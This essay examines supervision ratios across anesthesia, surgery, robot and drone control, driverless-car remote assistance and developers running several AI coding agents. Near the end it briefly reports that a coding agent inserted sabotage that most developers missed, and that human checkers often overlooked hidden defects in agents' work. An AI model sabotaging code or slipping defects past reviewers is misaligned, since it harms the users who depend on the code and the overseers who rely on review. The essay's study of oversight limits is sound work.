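Many American anesthesiologists already cover three or four operating rooms at once. English hospitals would need the same ratio for anaesthesia associates to save money at current salaries. The American anesthesiologists sign in and out of each case electronically, so researchers can work out how many patients each one was covering at any minute and what happened to those patients. But schedulers did not assign these ratios at random, and they often had medical reasons for their choices.

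### Two rooms or four

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, by Michael Burns and colleagues at the University of Michigan, began with 3.6 million operations from 2010 to 2017. The researchers kept major inpatient operations on adults, most of which had a nurse anesthetist in the room under an anesthesiologist's direction. They excluded types of surgery for which hospitals usually fix the staffing ratio in advance, such as heart operations, liver transplants and cesarean sections, and cases in which residents played a large part. After matching, 578,815 patients at 23 hospitals remained.

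The number of rooms an anesthesiologist covers changes during an operation as other cases start and finish, so Burns and colleagues averaged it over time. In their example, the anesthesiologist covers two rooms for 12 minutes of a two-hour operation, three rooms for 60 minutes and four rooms for 48. The average is (2 × 12 + 3 × 60 + 4 × 48) ÷ 120 = 3.3, which puts the patient in the "three to four" group.

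They then counted the patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication, meaning serious bleeding, an infection, or trouble with the heart, lungs, digestive system or urinary system.

| Average number of operations covered | Matched patients | Raw rate of death or major complication | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 48,555 | 4.88% | 5.48% |
| More than one, up to two | 247,057 | 5.06% | 5.06% (reference group) |
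| More than two, up to three | 216,193 | 5.23% | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 67,010 | 5.74% | 5.75% |

The rate in the busiest group is 14% higher than in the one-to-two group. The absolute difference is 0.69 percentage points, or one extra affected patient in every 145. In the group with two to three operations, there is one extra affected patient in about 530.

Suppose four rooms each handle four operations a day. If the higher ratio causes the whole gap, splitting those rooms between two anesthesiologists instead of one would prevent one death or major complication about every nine days, and the hospital would pay for nine extra days of an anesthesiologist's time. That could well be worth the money if there are enough anesthesiologists to hire.

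Most of the prevented harm would be complications. Only 0.45% of all patients died, so if deaths rose by the same 14%, the busiest group would have about one extra death per 1,600 operations. Burns and colleagues could not grade how severe each complication was.

Sachin Kheterpal, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that addressing the underlying differences in care could reduce adverse events for "hundreds of thousands of patients". That seems too high, because if one patient were spared in every 145 operations, sparing even 200,000 would take 29 million operations at the highest ratio.

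### Whether the first extra room adds risk

The strangest result is that, after adjustment, patients whose anesthesiologist had no other case did worse than patients whose anesthesiologist covered up to two (5.48% against 5.06%), a statistically significant difference. Taken literally, this would mean that anesthesiologists are safer when they cover a second room.

More likely, some hospitals gave these patients a dedicated anesthesiologist because staff were worried about them for reasons the database doesn't record. Burns and colleagues point out that an anesthesiologist may also have only one room because the hospital is quiet that day. The group therefore probably includes some unusually risky patients and some ordinary ones, and Burns and colleagues doubt that much can be learned from it about typical practice.

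The raw rates rise steadily from the first group to the last, so the answer depends on the adjustment. Operation length may be one reason the adjustment matters. An anesthesiologist is less likely to take on a second case during a short operation, and short operations tend to have fewer complications. A raw rate of 4.88% could therefore be high for such operations once the model accounts for length. Adjustment changed the rate by at most 0.02 percentage points in the two busier groups.

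The study therefore doesn't show whether the first extra room adds risk. It gives better evidence that risk rises faster as more rooms are added, since it rose by 0.19 points from the second group to the third and by 0.50 points from the third to the fourth. Waiting times in a queue accelerate in much the same way. The curve stops at four rooms because Medicare pays much less above that number, and the hospitals had few such cases.

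### Other explanations for the gap

The matching accounted for age, weight, general health, chronic illnesses, the type and length of the operation, and the hospital. Burns and colleagues note that busier anesthesiologists tended to get healthier patients and lower-risk operations. This is the most obvious remaining source of bias, and if the matching did not fully remove it, the true effect of a high ratio is larger than 14%.

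A crowded hospital could produce the opposite bias. When every anesthesiologist has four rooms, the surgeons, recovery nurses and ward staff are probably stretched too. Suppose the number of rooms an anesthesiologist covers has no effect on patients, and 4.5% of them have a bad outcome on calm days and 7% on crowded days. If 22% of the operations in the one-to-two group and half of those in the three-to-four group fall on crowded days, the rates come out at 5.05% and 5.75%, which is almost exactly the published gap.

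The made-up effect of crowding is large but not absurd. Burns and colleagues cite a review in which 18 of 30 studies of inpatients and 9 of 12 studies of intensive care found that deaths rose when hospitals were short of capacity. They also say they could not measure other clinicians' overload. A hospital that responded to the study by hiring only anesthesiologists might therefore get less improvement than it expected.

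The small number of hospitals is another weakness. Staffing practices differ between hospitals, and propensity-score matching does not guarantee that both patients in a pair came from the same hospital. With only 23 hospitals, a few that combine high ratios with poor aftercare could shift the result. The confidence intervals are narrow mostly because there are so many patients.

It is also uncertain how a high ratio would cause harm, because the study did not record what the anesthesiologists did. Two patients might need the physician at the same moment, which Epstein and Dexter found happens most often at the start of the day. Rescue might also be slower if a nurse anesthetist calls about falling blood pressure while the physician is busy with someone else. Staggered starts would help with the first problem, but only spare capacity would help with the second, because emergencies can't be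 scheduled.

A time-weighted average hides the largest number of rooms an anesthesiologist covered at once and when that happened. An anesthesiologist who covers three rooms throughout an operation has the same average as one who covers two for half of it and four for the other half. If the patient wakes up during the four-room half, the second arrangement may be much more dangerous.

When Epstein and Dexter published their findings in 2012, the officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists objected in a letter, *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety* (2012). The journal that published the 2022 study printed three letters about it, including *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome* (Dutton, Tsai and Hudson, 2023), and the Michigan team replied.

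Kheterpal said the finding needed replication, and no other group seems to have replicated it. A 2026 study reported by ReachMD examined how long anesthesiologists had been working, rather than how many rooms they covered. The risk was 1.1 percentage points higher after long hours when the threshold was 12 hours, but there was no difference when it was 20.

*Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* summarizes the mixed results of research on intensive care, where the ratio is patients per doctor. In France, Neuraz and colleagues found in 2015 that deaths per shift were twice as high when a doctor had more than 14 patients as when a doctor had fewer than eight. A British study also found more deaths at higher ratios, but a study in Australia and New Zealand did not, nor did a 2023 study of 29 American units by Kahn and colleagues. Some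 of the disagreement may come from averaging the ratio over long periods, which hides the worst hours even more than averaging over one operation does.

### Surgeons with two operations at once

Surgeons also cover more than one operating room. *Ethics in the operating room* describes overlapping surgery, in which junior surgeons stay for the whole operation while the lead surgeon performs or oversees only the most important or difficult parts. The lead surgeon therefore supervises but can also do the hardest work.

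*Association of Overlapping Surgery with Perioperative Outcomes* (Sun, Mello and colleagues, 2019) compared 8,224 overlapping operations with about 58,000 others at eight centers. The patients had hip or knee replacements, spine surgery, coronary bypass surgery or brain surgery. An operation counted as overlapping if the surgeon had another case under way for at least an hour of it, or for the whole operation if it lasted less than an hour.

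| Outcome, after adjustment | Overlapping | Not overlapping | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, all patients | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.7) |
| Complications, all patients | 12.8% | 11.8% | 0.9 points (−0.1 to 1.9) |
| Death in hospital, high-risk patients | 5.8% | 4.7% | 1.2 points (0.1 to 2.2) |
| Complications, high-risk patients | 29.2% | 27.0% | 2.3 points (0.3 to 4.3) |
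| Length of operation | 204 minutes | 173 minutes | 30 minutes (24 to 37) |

Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) gives the usual summary of these results. The exceptions are high-risk patients and patients having coronary bypass surgery, who did worse when their surgeon had an overlapping operation.

"Safe overall" is generous. The estimated increase in complications for all patients was 0.9 points, larger than the 0.69-point difference between two rooms and four in the anesthesia study. It was not statistically significant because there were far fewer operations. The two studies measured different outcomes, but their results are compatible, so it would be a mistake to conclude that dividing a surgeon's attention among more patients is harmless while dividing an anesthesiologist's is not.

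The result for high-risk patients is the most useful for setting a ratio. If overlap causes the difference, it leads to one extra death for about every 85 such patients. A hospital could exclude these patients and keep most of its overlapping schedule. That would set the delegation boundary by case, and it would probably prevent more deaths per hour of surgeons' time than a lower ratio for everyone.

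The extra half hour weakens the argument that overlap is efficient. If overlap causes the delay, a surgeon who keeps two rooms going finishes two operations in 204 minutes instead of one in 173. The surgeon's output rises by 70%, but each room's falls by 15%. *Double trouble with double-booking* argues that supporters of overlap consider only the surgeon's output. An operating room full of nurses and equipment is expensive, so total productivity can fall even though the surgeon is never idle.

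A count of overlapping minutes also does not show who was operating in the meantime. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, raised this objection to a later study of 87,000 cases, which did not record how complex the overlapping work was or how far the junior surgeons had progressed. A senior surgeon's hour-long absence may be reckless with a beginner even if it would be trivial with a resident close to graduation.

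### Residents with and without a consultant in the room

Goh, Png and colleagues (2026) directly studied how closely surgeons were supervised in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*. They followed patients aged 60 or over at 77 British hospitals and had the surgeon's grade and level of supervision for 24,067 operations. Consultants, who are senior specialists, performed 12,702 of these and residents performed 11,365. A resident counted as supervised if a consultant was in the operating room, even if the consultant only watched. Some residents counted as unsupervised could presumably still telephone a consultant.

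Over the next four months, patients of supervised and unsupervised residents died at about the same rate. The hazard ratio for unsupervised residents' patients was 1.01 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference in death rates. Since 12.9% of the supervised residents' patients died, that interval corresponds to a range of roughly 15 fewer to 19 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The study can't exclude an increase of 19 per 1,000, which would be a serious harm.

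Other research on residents has the same limitation. *Association of resident training with complication risk* pooled studies of hip and knee replacements and found no significant difference in early deaths between operations with residents and operations by specialists. But the residents' group had only 24 deaths, and the interval around the estimate ran from 21% fewer deaths to twice as many.

In the hip-fracture study, the complications are more revealing than the deaths:

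| | Supervised residents' patients | Unsupervised residents' patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the operation** | | |
| In the two most severe classes of illness | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Kidney failure | 9.3% | 6.1% |
| Cognitive impairment | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| **In the four months afterwards** | | |
| Death | 12.9% | 11.5% |
| Another operation | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Acute kidney injury | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 0.6% |

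After adjustment, unsupervised residents' patients still had a 58% lower risk of acute kidney injury and a 45% lower risk of a heart attack. This is probably because consultants went to the operations on frailer patients and the adjustment captured only part of the difference. It is hard to believe that a consultant's presence more than doubles the risk of kidney injury.

The consultants probably selected the residents too. Goh and colleagues say that residents who operated alone would already have shown the necessary competence, so the supervised group contained more beginners. Unsupervised residents treated more undisplaced fractures, in which the bone has not shifted, but also more of one unstable type, so their cases weren't uniformly easier.

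Goh and colleagues acknowledge that selection probably explains much of the pattern, and they warn against leaving all residents unsupervised. They still conclude that the data support the safety of letting residents operate independently "with appropriate case selection". That conclusion is reasonable if the policy includes case selection. The study does not support dropping supervision and assigning cases at random.

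### How good case selection hides the value of supervision

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 easier and 1,000 harder hip fractures a year, and has enough consultants to supervise half the operations. Among easier cases, 8% of patients die with a consultant in the room and 9% without. Among harder cases, 18% die with a consultant and 25% without. Supervision therefore lowers the death rate by 1 percentage point in easier cases and 7 points in harder ones.

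| Cases the consultants supervise | Supervised patients who die | Unsupervised patients who die | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 easier ones | 8% | 25% | 330 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 13% | 17% | 300 |
| 650 harder and 350 easier | 14.5% | 14.6% | 291 |
| The 1,000 harder ones | 18% | 9% | 270 |

A researcher comparing supervised and unsupervised operations at the hospital in the third row would find no difference in death rates. At the hospital in the fourth row, supervision would appear to double the death rate, even though that hospital has the fewest deaths. The better a hospital is at sending its consultants where they are needed, the worse supervision looks in this simple comparison.

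Adjusting for recorded illness removes only part of this effect, as it did with the veterans' nurse practitioners. A consultant may decide to attend after seeing the patient struggle for breath or the resident hesitate the week before, and databases are unlikely to record either.

Patient selection also affects how much weight each study deserves. In the anesthesia study, hospitals tended to give the busiest anesthesiologists the healthier patients, which would have made their results look better, yet those patients still did worse. Crowding might have produced that finding. In the hip-fracture study, selection favored the unsupervised residents, so equal mortality is much weaker evidence that supervision makes no difference.

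Good delegation includes choosing which cases to supervise. In the example, sending consultants to the harder cases instead of choosing at random prevents 30 deaths a year with the same number of consultants. Supervision is most useful where it most improves the outcome, which may not be with the sickest patients if some of them would die whoever operated.

Consultants will sometimes mistake a complex fracture for a simple one. A hospital that lets residents work unsupervised more often should therefore track both patient deaths and how often residents have to call for help midway through cases that looked easy.

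To find out what a consultant's presence adds, researchers would need operations in which whether the consultant was present depended on chance. They could use days when a consultant intended to supervise but had to leave for another emergency. Those are likely to be busy days, so researchers would have to compare them with equally busy days when the consultant stayed.

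## Experiments with one person supervising several machines

Researchers can assign supervision ratios at random more easily in a laboratory than in a hospital. They can give the same person two simulated robots in one session and eight in another, in random order, and count what goes wrong. This removes the selection problem that makes patient records hard to interpret. But the sessions last minutes rather than whole shifts, and losing a robot has no real consequences.

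### How many robots people keep busy

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood (2004) later tested the fan-out formula in *Fan-out*. In their experiments, groups of eight people raced for prizes to find ten hidden targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving.

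| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and keeps going | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The controls were the same throughout, but the number of robots one person could supervise ranged from one to nine. When people had to scroll to see the whole maze, they kept about a fifth fewer of the best robots busy. A figure for how many machines one person can supervise therefore means little without details of the machine, the task and the display.

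Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people turned robots around early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. So neglect time depends on both how long the machine can run unattended and how long the supervisor is willing to leave it alone. A company that takes an agent's neglect time from a benchmark will probably overestimate it for the same reason.

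The prizes also made a difference. In earlier sessions, some students took their pay without really trying, and fan-out was often low even though they were clearly capable of more. An engineer doing routine supervision of agents may be more like those students than the ones competing for prizes.

### Two, four, six or eight robots

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured how much work robots got done, which isn't the same as keeping them moving. Twelve people, most of them students, directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots fetched objects from a maze that "blew up" at the end, destroying any robot still inside. Each time a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for interpreting a camera image.

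The number of objects collected rose until people had six robots and then leveled off. Teams of six or eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more from deep in the maze. People also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with missing an object.

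People with eight robots spent about as long on each interaction as people with two, but they made worse choices about which robot to help next. The queue model leaves this problem out because it treats every waiting machine as equally urgent.

Crandall and Cummings then tried to predict the best team size from sessions with a single team size, as a manager might after a small pilot. The simple fan-out formula gave a higher estimate when people had more robots in the session. With two robots, people fussed over routes and interrupted robots that were doing fine, which made neglect time look short. With eight, they left the robots alone for longer. None of the four published methods they tried was consistently correct. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) proposed a new model and found it more accurate than the earlier ones.

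### Trouble that the supervisor doesn't notice

In the queue model, a free supervisor attends to a waiting machine at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that this assumption was badly wrong. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defenses. In each of two half-hour sessions, 7 or 13 events forced them to change the plan.

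Cummings and Mitchell separated three kinds of waiting. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the supervisor worked out what to do about them, 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds because the supervisor, though otherwise idle, hadn't noticed they needed help. For example, some people forgot about a drone that was circling over its target. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

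Cummings and Mitchell correct the fan-out formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. This reduced estimated capacity by 36% to 67% for the busier sessions. In the earlier example, where agents work for 18 minutes and need 2 minutes of help, an average wait of 80 seconds would reduce fan-out from 10 to 6.4, and a wait of just under six minutes would reduce it to 3.3.

These capacities are calculated, because everyone in the experiment had four drones. The correction also seems too harsh, since it counts a machine's time in the queue as a demand on the supervisor's attention, even though the supervisor is helping another machine during that time. That may be why its estimates in Crandall and Cummings' maze were steadier than the simple formula's but too low.

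The 36% reduction came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds. People struggled most with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result is a reason to test whether a dashboard for AI agents saves attention before assuming that it does.

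Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queue model, with the same 18 minutes of unattended work and 2 minutes of attention per agent, a supervisor passes 70% with eight agents, two fewer than the simple fan-out of ten.

### Which decisions the person keeps

In other simulations, the limit ranged from one vehicle to twelve. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared these simulations by how much of the work the software did. In all of them, software flew the vehicles.

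| Simulated vehicles | Routes | Mission decisions | Most vehicles handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Person decides | Person decides | 1 |
| Small drones, autopilot | Person approves | Person decides | 2 |
| Small drones, automatic alerts | Person decides | Person approves | 2 |
| Drones in two other projects | Person approves, or in some versions can only veto | Person approves | 4 |
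| Combat drones | Person approves | Person picks from options or approves | 5 |
| Search munitions | Automatic | Person approves or can only veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Person approves | 12 |

Removing a whole class of decisions from the supervisor seems to have done more to raise the number of vehicles one person can handle than replacing approvals with vetoes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the jump from about five vehicles to eight or more to the use of vetoes. But in their own table, the people supervising twelve missiles still approved mission decisions and had nothing to do with routes.

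The comparison is rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and in most of the studies, "handled" meant that an expert observer found the performance acceptable. Operators also have little time to intervene during a missile's fast one-way flight. Still, the pattern fits the fan-out arithmetic, in which each additional approval shortens neglect time. An employer who wants engineers to supervise more agents should probably look first for decisions that no human needs to make.

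### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) appears to contradict all these numbers. It covers field exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran at Army training sites built to resemble towns. In the last exercise, one trained "swarm commander" directed more than 100 ground and aerial robots and completed the missions, often under difficult conditions.

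The commander decided tactics and assigned tasks, while the vehicles and their software had to handle movement. An order to surround a building, for example, can set dozens of robots in motion without the commander choosing a path for any of them. *GURU* (2026) points out that nobody can choose a route, prevent a collision, assign a goal and repair a radio link for every vehicle before the situation changes.

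Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue. In the last exercise they also wore sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate five components of workload and combine them into a total. The total frequently passed the overload threshold, though Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". According to ZME Science, having to devise a new tactic or reconsider who was doing what often caused these peaks, rather than the number of robots.

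That explains most of the apparent contradiction with the laboratory results. Each robot in the maze had its own errand and needed its own decisions. If 100 robots work in five groups, each under one order, the commander has about five things to keep track of, within the range Crandall and Cummings found. A swarm also has spare members, so if three of the twenty robots around a building break down, the building may still be surrounded.

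Fifty AI agents resemble the swarm in the DARPA exercises when they are all searching one program for the same bug. When they are making unrelated changes, they resemble the robots in the maze, and the success of the DARPA exercises is not evidence that one person can supervise them.

The count of one supervisor is also debatable. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team's swarm in the same DARPA program, which had five human roles, including an operator who turned the mission plan into tactics and a "health engineer" who watched the communications network and the condition of individual robots. A company that copies the 1:100 ratio without the health engineer copies only part of the arrangement.

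The exercises also couldn't show at what number of vehicles performance starts to fall. Each exercise used more vehicles than the last, but the teams also had more experience, so nobody compared 50 robots with 100 under equal conditions. Mission completion is a coarse measure too, because a commander who is overloaded for three minutes may get through safely nine times and lose control the tenth, when a serious fault occurs during those minutes.

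A separate DARPA contest in tunnels and caves allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need almost no human help. At the team's first event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, and the team concluded that quick human intervention was useful. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the interface reduced it.

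### Automation complacency

A supervisor can also look at a machine's output without checking it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

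The definition matters because checking less is often sensible. Suppose an agent gets 99 changes in 100 right and each check takes 2 minutes. Finding one bad change then takes 200 minutes of checking on average. An engineer who skips the checks is making a reasonable choice if a bad change takes an hour to repair, but is complacent if a bad change can delete customers' data.

Complacency is especially relevant to supervision ratios because every extra agent adds tasks that compete for attention. An engineer who goes from two agents to eight will probably check each one less, even if the rules for checking stay the same. The review also gives little support to the idea that experienced staff can safely supervise more agents because they will stay alert. Experience may make them better at recognizing a fault, but only if they check the agent's work.

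Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe one drone simulation in which operators came to accept the software's "usually correct" proposals automatically, and attacked more things that weren't targets when they had more automation. Operators still had to approve each attack, so a log would have recorded a human authorizing every one. This resembles approval fatigue, in which people review requests less carefully and approve them out of habit as the requests pile up.

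During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system could fire by itself unless its operators vetoed the decision within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Complacency was at most part of the cause. The displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators lacked training, and 15 seconds would have been short even for an attentive operator with good information.

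### Experiments with several AI agents

Few experiments have yet tested people supervising several language-model agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft Research, report one in *ParallelPilot*. Sixteen Microsoft developers worked on two small apps for 20 minutes each, with six tasks per app. They used ordinary coding agents for both apps, but for one they also had ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time and shows which agents need attention.

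| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents they felt they could comfortably supervise in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Another plausible explanation is that a dashboard helps people see when an agent is stuck but not when its code is wrong.

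These numbers don't show how many agents a developer can handle, because Long and colleagues let people choose how many to run, so nobody had to cope with eight. Also, at most four tasks could sensibly run at once, since in each app two tasks changed the same file and another depended on the result of a fourth. Olsen and Wood had seen this problem in their mazes and called it task saturation, meaning that beyond some point more robots don't help with the job, however many the person could direct.

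Most importantly, the developers did not have to review or merge any code, which is often the slowest part of the work. The experiment measured only the work of starting agents, following them and answering their questions. Developers who also had to review the code might be able to supervise far fewer agents.

Long and colleagues had interviewed another 14 experienced developers beforehand, who reported similar numbers from their daily work. Eight of them usually ran three agents at once. The most each had ever run ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had given small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden, and several had discovered agents waiting for answers to questions the developers had never seen. Drones also waited unnoticed in the drone experiment, but here the software can send an alert.

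A supervisor cannot read everything that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and the supervisor also needs time to think about the output.

Other recent experiments have examined how well people check agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work done by AI agents. They tested the work and looked over the results, but not in ways that could reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot, so supervisors' confidence is a poor basis for setting a supervision ratio. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding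 agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

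## Records from driverless vehicles and drones

Driverless taxis and trucks offer evidence of remote supervision on public roads, where mistakes can hurt people, and at a scale no laboratory can match. The companies that run them employ remote assistants to answer requests from the vehicles. Most public information about this work comes from those companies, which choose what to disclose.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters. Several of the letters describe hiring and training in detail, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's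 office. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell how busy the assistants are.

### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's letter describes a request roughly as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without an answer.
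2. Software passes the question to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of request.
3. The car remains in control and keeps working on the question. In the vast majority of cases, it settles the matter before the assistant replies.
4. The assistant reviews the scene and replies with a piece of information or a suggested path. The average time from question to reply is "a matter of seconds".
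5. The car checks the advice against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car lets a cyclist pass before it takes the suggested path.
6. The assistant returns to a shared pool, and the next request may come from any car.

Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car throughout its trip. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, contrasts this with an aircraft dispatcher, who follows each flight from start to finish.

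At a given ratio, vehicles also wait less for help when they share a pool of assistants. In the earlier queue example, with one supervisor for ten agents, requests waited an average of 4 minutes. If ten supervisors share a hundred agents, the average wait falls to about 1.2 minutes, because when several agents ask for help together, another supervisor is usually free. Sharing helps much less when the whole fleet needs attention at once.

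The seven companies give their remote staff different powers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behavior | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path, usually when it is stopped or moving very slowly | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
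| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or move the car a short distance at low speed | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but a senior team can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a final step for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The remote operator can take over only at 2 mph or less.

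A person driving a car remotely has to give it full attention, so the supervision ratio during that time is one to one. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 4 feet in that time at 10 mph, and 29 feet at 65 mph. Delay matters less when a person only advises the car, because the car can check whether the scene has changed. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to its Philippine ones. That difference is trivial compared with the minutes a car may wait if every assistant is busy.

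### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 17, 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, more than three times the highest number in the simulations that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared.

The number of vehicles per assistant depends on which vehicles are counted. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If cars averaged 15 mph while in use, which is a guess, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or 23 per assistant.

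The assistants' total working time gives a firmer limit on how much help they can provide. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 7 × 24 × 60 = 705,600 minutes a week. Over four million miles, that allows at most one minute of help for every 5.7 miles, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 rides Waymo was providing a week.

The true amount must be lower, because assistants sometimes wait for requests and some of them deal with collisions and the police. In several studies, operators performed worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If assistants are busy 70% of the time, the limit is one minute for every 8 miles.

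A limit on minutes still says little about how often the cars ask:

| Average time per request | Most requests 70 assistants could handle in a week | Miles driven per request at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.2 million | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 1.4 million | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 706,000 | 5.7 |
| 5 minutes | 141,000 | 28 |

Companies with the same supervision ratio could differ widely in how often their cars request help. Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so its staffing would allow each car to make a request nearly every mile, or only once every thousand miles. Suppose two companies each have Waymo's mileage and staff, and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car at the first company makes a request every 3 miles, the assistants are busy 94% of the time and a small surge would overwhelm them. If each car at the second makes one every 300 miles, the assistants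 are busy 1% of the time.

Waymo says that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, but it calls the raw number immaterial to the cars' performance because the cars resolve most requests without help. That is a reasonable objection to judging the cars' driving by the number of requests, but a poor reason to withhold the number from a city that wants to know whether Waymo has enough staff, because a remote assistant may spend time on a request that the car is about to resolve itself.

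Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by about 89%. But these figures are only shares, and other kinds of interactions may have grown.

Waymo's safety record suggests that so few assistants can be enough on ordinary days. The company reports that its vehicles had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo has not published a comparison of different supervision ratios, so the record doesn't show how much the assistants contributed or whether more would have helped.

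The ratio is probably also out of date. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September 2026, not far below the February total for all of Waymo's cities. Waymo may have hired more assistants since, or its cars may need less help.

### Rules for the people who supervise

Waymo's remote assistants must pass a test for each type of request before answering real ones, and the software gives them only the tools they have passed tests for. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines and do not handle the most complex cases, which go to a senior team in the United States that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb,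 according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The student reported minor injuries.

An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate and must retrain before answering live requests again. All assistants must recertify every six months. Team leads check a sample of past requests and use what they find in monthly coaching sessions.

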